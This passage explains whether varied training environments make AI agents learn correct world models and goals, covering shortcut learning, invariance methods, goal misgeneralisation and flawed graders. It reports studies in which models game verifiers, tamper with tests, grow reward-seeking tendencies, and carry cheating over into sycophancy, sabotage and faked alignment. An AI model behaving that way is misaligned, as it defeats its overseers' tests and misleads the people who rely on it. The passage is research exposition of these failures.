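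Large language models fall between these cases. They learn mostly by predicting text, but the text covers a very wide range of situations, and reinforcement learning then trains them to pursue goals that take many steps. The networks in the taxi and orbit studies learned from a single kind of data and had at most 1.5 billion weights, so their failures don't show what a large model will do after much richer training.

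### What a decisive test would measure

To find out, researchers would need an environment whose rules they know exactly and which can't have appeared in the models' pretraining text, such as a random one with 20 states, 5 actions and invented names. They would give each model the same record of experience in it, so that differences in experience couldn't explain differences in the results.

A model of the world would predict the consequences of long sequences of actions. In their survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a world model's accuracy over a single step from its consistency over many steps and its usefulness to an agent. They cite about 99% single-step accuracy in structured text environments such as ALFWorld. If errors were independent, a model with that accuracy would complete 50 steps without a mistake only 61% of the time.

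A model might describe the rules correctly but ignore them when it acts, so the researchers would test its choices as well as its predictions. They would give it either-or goals of increasing length, calculate the transition probabilities that its choices imply, and compare these with the true ones. They would then change one rule, tell the model about the change, and check whether it adjusted the choices that depend on that rule and no others. They would also have the model reach the same state by different routes, to see whether its choices depend on the state or on how it got there.

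To measure the effect of rich training, they would repeat all this with models of several sizes, varying the number of training environments but not the total amount of training. If variety produces world models, the recovered rules should become more accurate as environments are added, and their accuracy should predict success at goals unlike those in training. If success at familiar kinds of goal rises while the recovered rules stay inaccurate, the extra environments have mainly taught the model more shortcuts.

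## Patterns shared by every training environment: wrong cues and wrong goals

Extra environments can expose a shortcut only if it fails in some of them. Suppose an agent practises in web shops that all list their products by price, and its task is always to buy the cheapest. It could learn to compare prices, or it could learn to buy the first item on the list. Both rules succeed in every shop. By Bayes' rule,

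odds after training = odds before training × P(results | "buy the first") / P(results | "buy the cheapest"),

and since the results are identical, the fraction is 1. If the network and its training algorithm favour "buy the first" by four to one at the start, they still favour it by four to one after a million shops.

A single shop that doesn't sort by price would distinguish the two rules. If one shop in a thousand is like this, the chance that a training set of N shops contains none is 0.999^N, or 37% for 1,000 shops and 0.7% for 5,000. If every shop the developer can build sorts by price, the chance is 100% however many shops the training set contains.

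### Using differences between environments

When a misleading cue varies across training environments, an algorithm can sometimes find it without being told what to look for. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) studied families of environments that share hidden states, rewards and effects of actions, and differ only in what the agent observes.

In one experiment, an agent had to swing up a pole attached to a cart. The researchers added a little noise to the agent's reading of the true state. They also gave it a noise-free copy of the state, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test. A simplified version shows why the agent might rely on the copy. The state is a single number with variance 1, the noise has variance 0.01, and the agent estimates the state using the weighted sum of the two inputs that minimises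 the squared error.

| Training | Weight on noisy state | Weight on copy | Estimate in the test when the state is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First environment only | 0 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Both environments, pooled | 0.91 | 0.05 | 1.07 |
| Both environments, invariant inputs only | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

With one environment, the copy is a better input than the noisy state. Pooling two environments removes most of the problem, because no single weight on the copy suits both. An invariance method removes the rest by keeping only inputs for which the same rule is best in every environment. It drops the copy, whose best weight when used alone is 1 in one environment and ½ in the other, and keeps the noisy state, whose best weight alone is 0.99 in both. In the actual experiment, Zhang and colleagues' method had a much smaller generalisation gap than ordinary training on the pooled environments.

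An agent also needs inputs that affect only later rewards. The position of the cart and the angle of the pole determine the current reward, but their velocities determine future ones. The linear version of the method therefore works backwards from the reward, finding the variables that predict it, then those that predict these variables, and so on. The number of combinations it must test grows exponentially with the number of variables, so it can't handle raw images. For those, the team trained a neural network to separate what the environments share from what is peculiar to each. When trained with only one background colour, this network could not identify which parts of the picture mattered.

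### When invariance fails

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure how strongly a set of environments varies its misleading cues by a number γ. In the simplest case, γ is the largest difference between two environments in the average value of any such cue. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the right rule. Otherwise, under their assumptions, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to

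1 / (|E| γ²),

where |E| is the number of environments. Four environments with γ = 1 are then worth as much as 400 with γ = 0.1.

This holds only if the differences between the environments expose every misleading cue. E environments have at most E − 1 independent differences, so a few environments can expose only a few independent cues. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that, for linear models, the invariance condition is certain to exclude the misleading features only when there are more environments than such features. Otherwise, a model can use some of these features, satisfy the condition and have a lower training error than the model the designers want.

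The requirement may be milder in practice. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced the method these proofs examine, calls its own theoretical requirement pessimistic and reports that two environments were often enough in its experiments. It gives no guarantee for nonlinear models, which include nearly all neural networks in use.

Finding the right rule can also take too much computation, even when there is enough data. Zhou and colleagues construct cases, with as few as two environments, in which exhaustive search finds the right rule from a moderate amount of data, but any fast algorithm that did the same would also solve a problem they assume to be intractable. Their result covers the worst case, so it doesn't imply that ordinary training sets are this hard.

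### Capable agents with the wrong goal

The wrong rule in the shop example was about what to buy, but an agent can also learn the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues something other than the goal its training rewarded. The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin are an example. They point out that this failure requires training varied enough to produce robust skills, because an agent that had only memorised button presses would fall into a pit in a new level.

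In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels helped a great deal, and moving it in more levels helped further. Agents in mazes needed more variation. When the cheese they had to reach was always in the upper right corner, they learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. This improved performance with cheese anywhere in the maze, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

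They also ran tests where the right answer is less obvious. Agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in their training determined whether colour or shape defined the goal. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed the reward.

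Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, work out when training may include too few revealing levels, meaning levels where an agent with the wrong goal scores lower than one with the right goal. If scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of training levels are revealing, the wrong goal lowers the average training score by at most α. Training that stops within ε of the best possible score may therefore stop at the wrong goal if α is no greater than ε. Suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are revealing, and the wrong goal lowers the score by at least 0.8 in each revealing deployment level. The agent can then be within 0.01 of the best possible training score and still lose at least 0.72 on average in deployment. The theorem shows that this can happen, but whether it does depends on which goal the network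 learns more easily.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, which is the best achievable score in a level minus the agent's score. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret only when the cheese is elsewhere, so training concentrates on those levels until the agent goes for the cheese. An agent trained to within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret then loses at most ε under any mixture of levels that the generator can produce. In grid-maze experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on a fixed mixture, although they still failed sometimes.

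Choosing levels by a different measure might miss the problem. Matthews and colleagues selected physics puzzles by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, so levels where the agent always fails get no weight. If an agent never reached cheese outside the corner, that rule would exclude the levels the agent needs to train on.

Using regret requires a generator that can produce revealing levels and a correct reward in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases.

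### When the wrong rule is simpler

A preference for simplicity can favour the wrong rule, as it plausibly does with "go right" in CoinRun. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, make this argument with the learning coefficient λ, singular learning theory's measure of complexity. After n training cases, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a simple, unintended solution over a complex, intended one is approximately

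(λ_intended − λ_simple) ln n − n (loss_simple − loss_intended).

Take a difference in λ of 50, and suppose that the simple solution costs 1 nat of extra loss in 1% of cases. It remains the favourite up to about 55,000 cases. If it fails in only 0.1% of cases, it remains the favourite up to about 670,000. If it never fails in training, the second term is zero and the first keeps growing, so more data of the same kind makes a Bayesian learner surer of the unintended solution. (In the shop example the odds stayed fixed because each rule was a single candidate. Here each solution is a region of weight space, and extra data shrink the region around the complex one faster.)

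Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues rely on the hypothesis that gradient descent tends toward the same solutions as a Bayesian learner when they apply the formula to ordinary training. The argument also works in the developer's favour whenever the intended solution is the simpler one.

### The grader is always there

Every environment used for reinforcement learning contains a grader. "Do what the user wants" and "do what the grader rewards" lead to the same behaviour wherever the grader is right. Where it is wrong, the second rule scores higher, so training actively favours it. Suppose that a model can solve a share s of tasks honestly and that a share h of all tasks can be passed by cheating. A model that cheats whenever it is stuck scores

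s + h(1 − s)

instead of s. With s = 60% and h = 5%, cheating raises the score to 62%. On harder tasks, with s = 20%, it raises the score to 24%. Adding environments whose graders are equally flawed leaves this advantage unchanged.

A flawed grader can reward memorisation directly. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models that had to find a logical rule behind labelled examples. The program that scored them checked only whether their answer gave each example the right label. After reinforcement learning, the models tended to list the labels one by one instead of stating a rule. These lists passed the check just as a correct rule would, although they cannot be used to label new examples.

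Better graders reduce the problem but don't necessarily remove it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained models on medical and scientific questions, with answers graded against written criteria. Even strong graders that applied the criteria correctly favoured some answers that judges without the criteria rated worse overall. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), current agents often exploit such weaknesses by writing solutions that work only for the automated tests or by tampering with the tests.

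A model that cheats may have learned only a few tricks rather than a general aim of pleasing graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, tested for the general aim. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. They taught one copy that graders reward a compact way of writing loops in Python and that OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops, and they taught the other the reverse. If, for example, the first copy writes 80% of its loops compactly and the second 30%, the model favours the grader's preference by 50 percentage points. Comparing copies with opposite beliefs rules out the possibility that the articles merely made one style more familiar.

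The team applied this to successive versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from a training run for capabilities, without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader generally grew during reinforcement learning, while preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law changed much less. The latest version's honesty also depended far more on what it believed graders rewarded. As a check, the team measured a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat, and found a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. A second model trained to cheat changed much less.

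These results cover one company's training run, and most of the tests concern coding style. The tendency grew with training, but the results don't show which environments caused it or whether a more varied set would have slowed its growth.

### Does cheating spread?

Several experiments found that models that learn to cheat in one environment also cheat in others, which suggests that they learn more than tricks specific to that environment. Models that learned to cheat in the small testbed of *Countdown-Code* (2026) also cheated on two collections of programming problems, although less often on the harder one. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found transfer between quite different kinds of exploit. Training that rewarded gaming code tests raised the rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training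 that rewarded sycophancy raised the rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. Rewarding both, along with needlessly long answers, had stronger effects than rewarding any one of the three.

In a 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on coding environments from the company's real production training, after it had learned about possible cheats from synthetic documents. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, learning to cheat led to misbehaviour in all of the study's evaluations, including sabotage, cooperation with malicious users and pretending to be aligned. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as a local exploit becoming a habit that carries over to other settings.

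Three measures reduced the spread: preventing the cheating, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, and making its safety training more diverse. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts had made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. So variety helped when the added environments rewarded good behaviour, but in the experiment with three kinds of exploit, variety among flawed rewards made things worse.

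Learning to cheat does not always lead to broader misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute repeated the study in 2026 with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, which reliably learned to cheat but showed broader misbehaviour less consistently. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, without the synthetic documents, and did not become severely misaligned. One suggested explanation is that nearly all the training environments involved software engineering, so the model learned to cheat only there. Earlier safety training may also have kept cheating separate from other bad behaviour. Training the same model with equally flawed graders in many unrelated fields would help decide between these explanations.

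In a post of 31 August 2026, Anthropic warned that reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning gets harder as models advance. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it said that its checks before release had not revealed how severe the misalignment was. It is now repairing or removing environments that reward misbehaviour, and expanding its alignment training. This is a developer's account of real training, and it includes no controlled comparison to show how much each environment contributed.

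*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This improvement could come from fewer exploitable environments or from better aims. But a model whose goal is to please graders would also stop cheating once it predicted that they would notice, so we can't identify the cause from the rate of cheating alone.

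### Do aims generalise like skills?

Ngo doubted in 2020 that varied training would reliably produce even general skills. *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* contrasts the "easy paths" hypothesis, that many environments push a sufficiently large model towards general intelligence, with the "hard paths" hypothesis, that few do and most leave it with narrow skills. Researchers once thought that chess, Go and StarCraft would require general intelligence, but narrow skill was enough to master each of them. As with the shop that sorts by price, a specialist and a general reasoner can both succeed in such environments.

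Ngo argues that human evolution is weak evidence for easy paths, because any beings who ask the question will find that their own environment was sufficient to produce them. Commenters on the essay objected that agents were still far from mastering existing environments, so the limits were algorithms and computing power. Another objection was that GPT-3 had acquired many human-like concepts from text alone. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence that environments matter less than the essay had suggested. The breadth of later language models is further evidence of this, at least for models that start from human text.

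There is an argument that an agent's aims will not generalise even if its skills do. Almost any environment penalises mistakes about the world. An agent that wrongly believes a command has saved its file will find the file missing, and a clever agent will then correct the belief without help from its trainers. An agent that has come to value high scores instead of satisfied users gets no such correction. It may notice the difference between the two, but it will judge that difference by the values it already has. Scale and a preference for simplicity help with skills because accurate beliefs are useful for nearly every task. They help much less with aims, because what people want is a narrow target that only a carefully designed reward can specify.

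The argument is strongest where graders are flawed, because the intended goal then scores lower than a competing goal. It is weaker for models trained on human text, which describes at length what people want. A model that understands users better is also more likely to learn the intended goal if something in training points to it.

The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes supplying more of these pointers by training models on the decisions developers worry about most, such as what to do when a user argues persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control. Developers would vary the setting and wording, and such cases might help even if they made up only a small share of the training data. The essay compares this to training a network to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines will probably recognise one with four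 but may fail on one with six, so the training set should include more unusual forks.

The essay concedes that this won't solve alignment on its own and could backfire. If the rest of training rewards ruthless pursuit of results, a model that concludes in a few lessons that it is merely a helpful assistant may reject that conclusion when it reasons about it later.

Every training example is graded, and adding more examples can't change that either. Developers can hide the signs of grading or make them misleading. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, a model with the right aims and a model that seeks reward can behave identically while being graded, and training can only reward behaviour that it grades.
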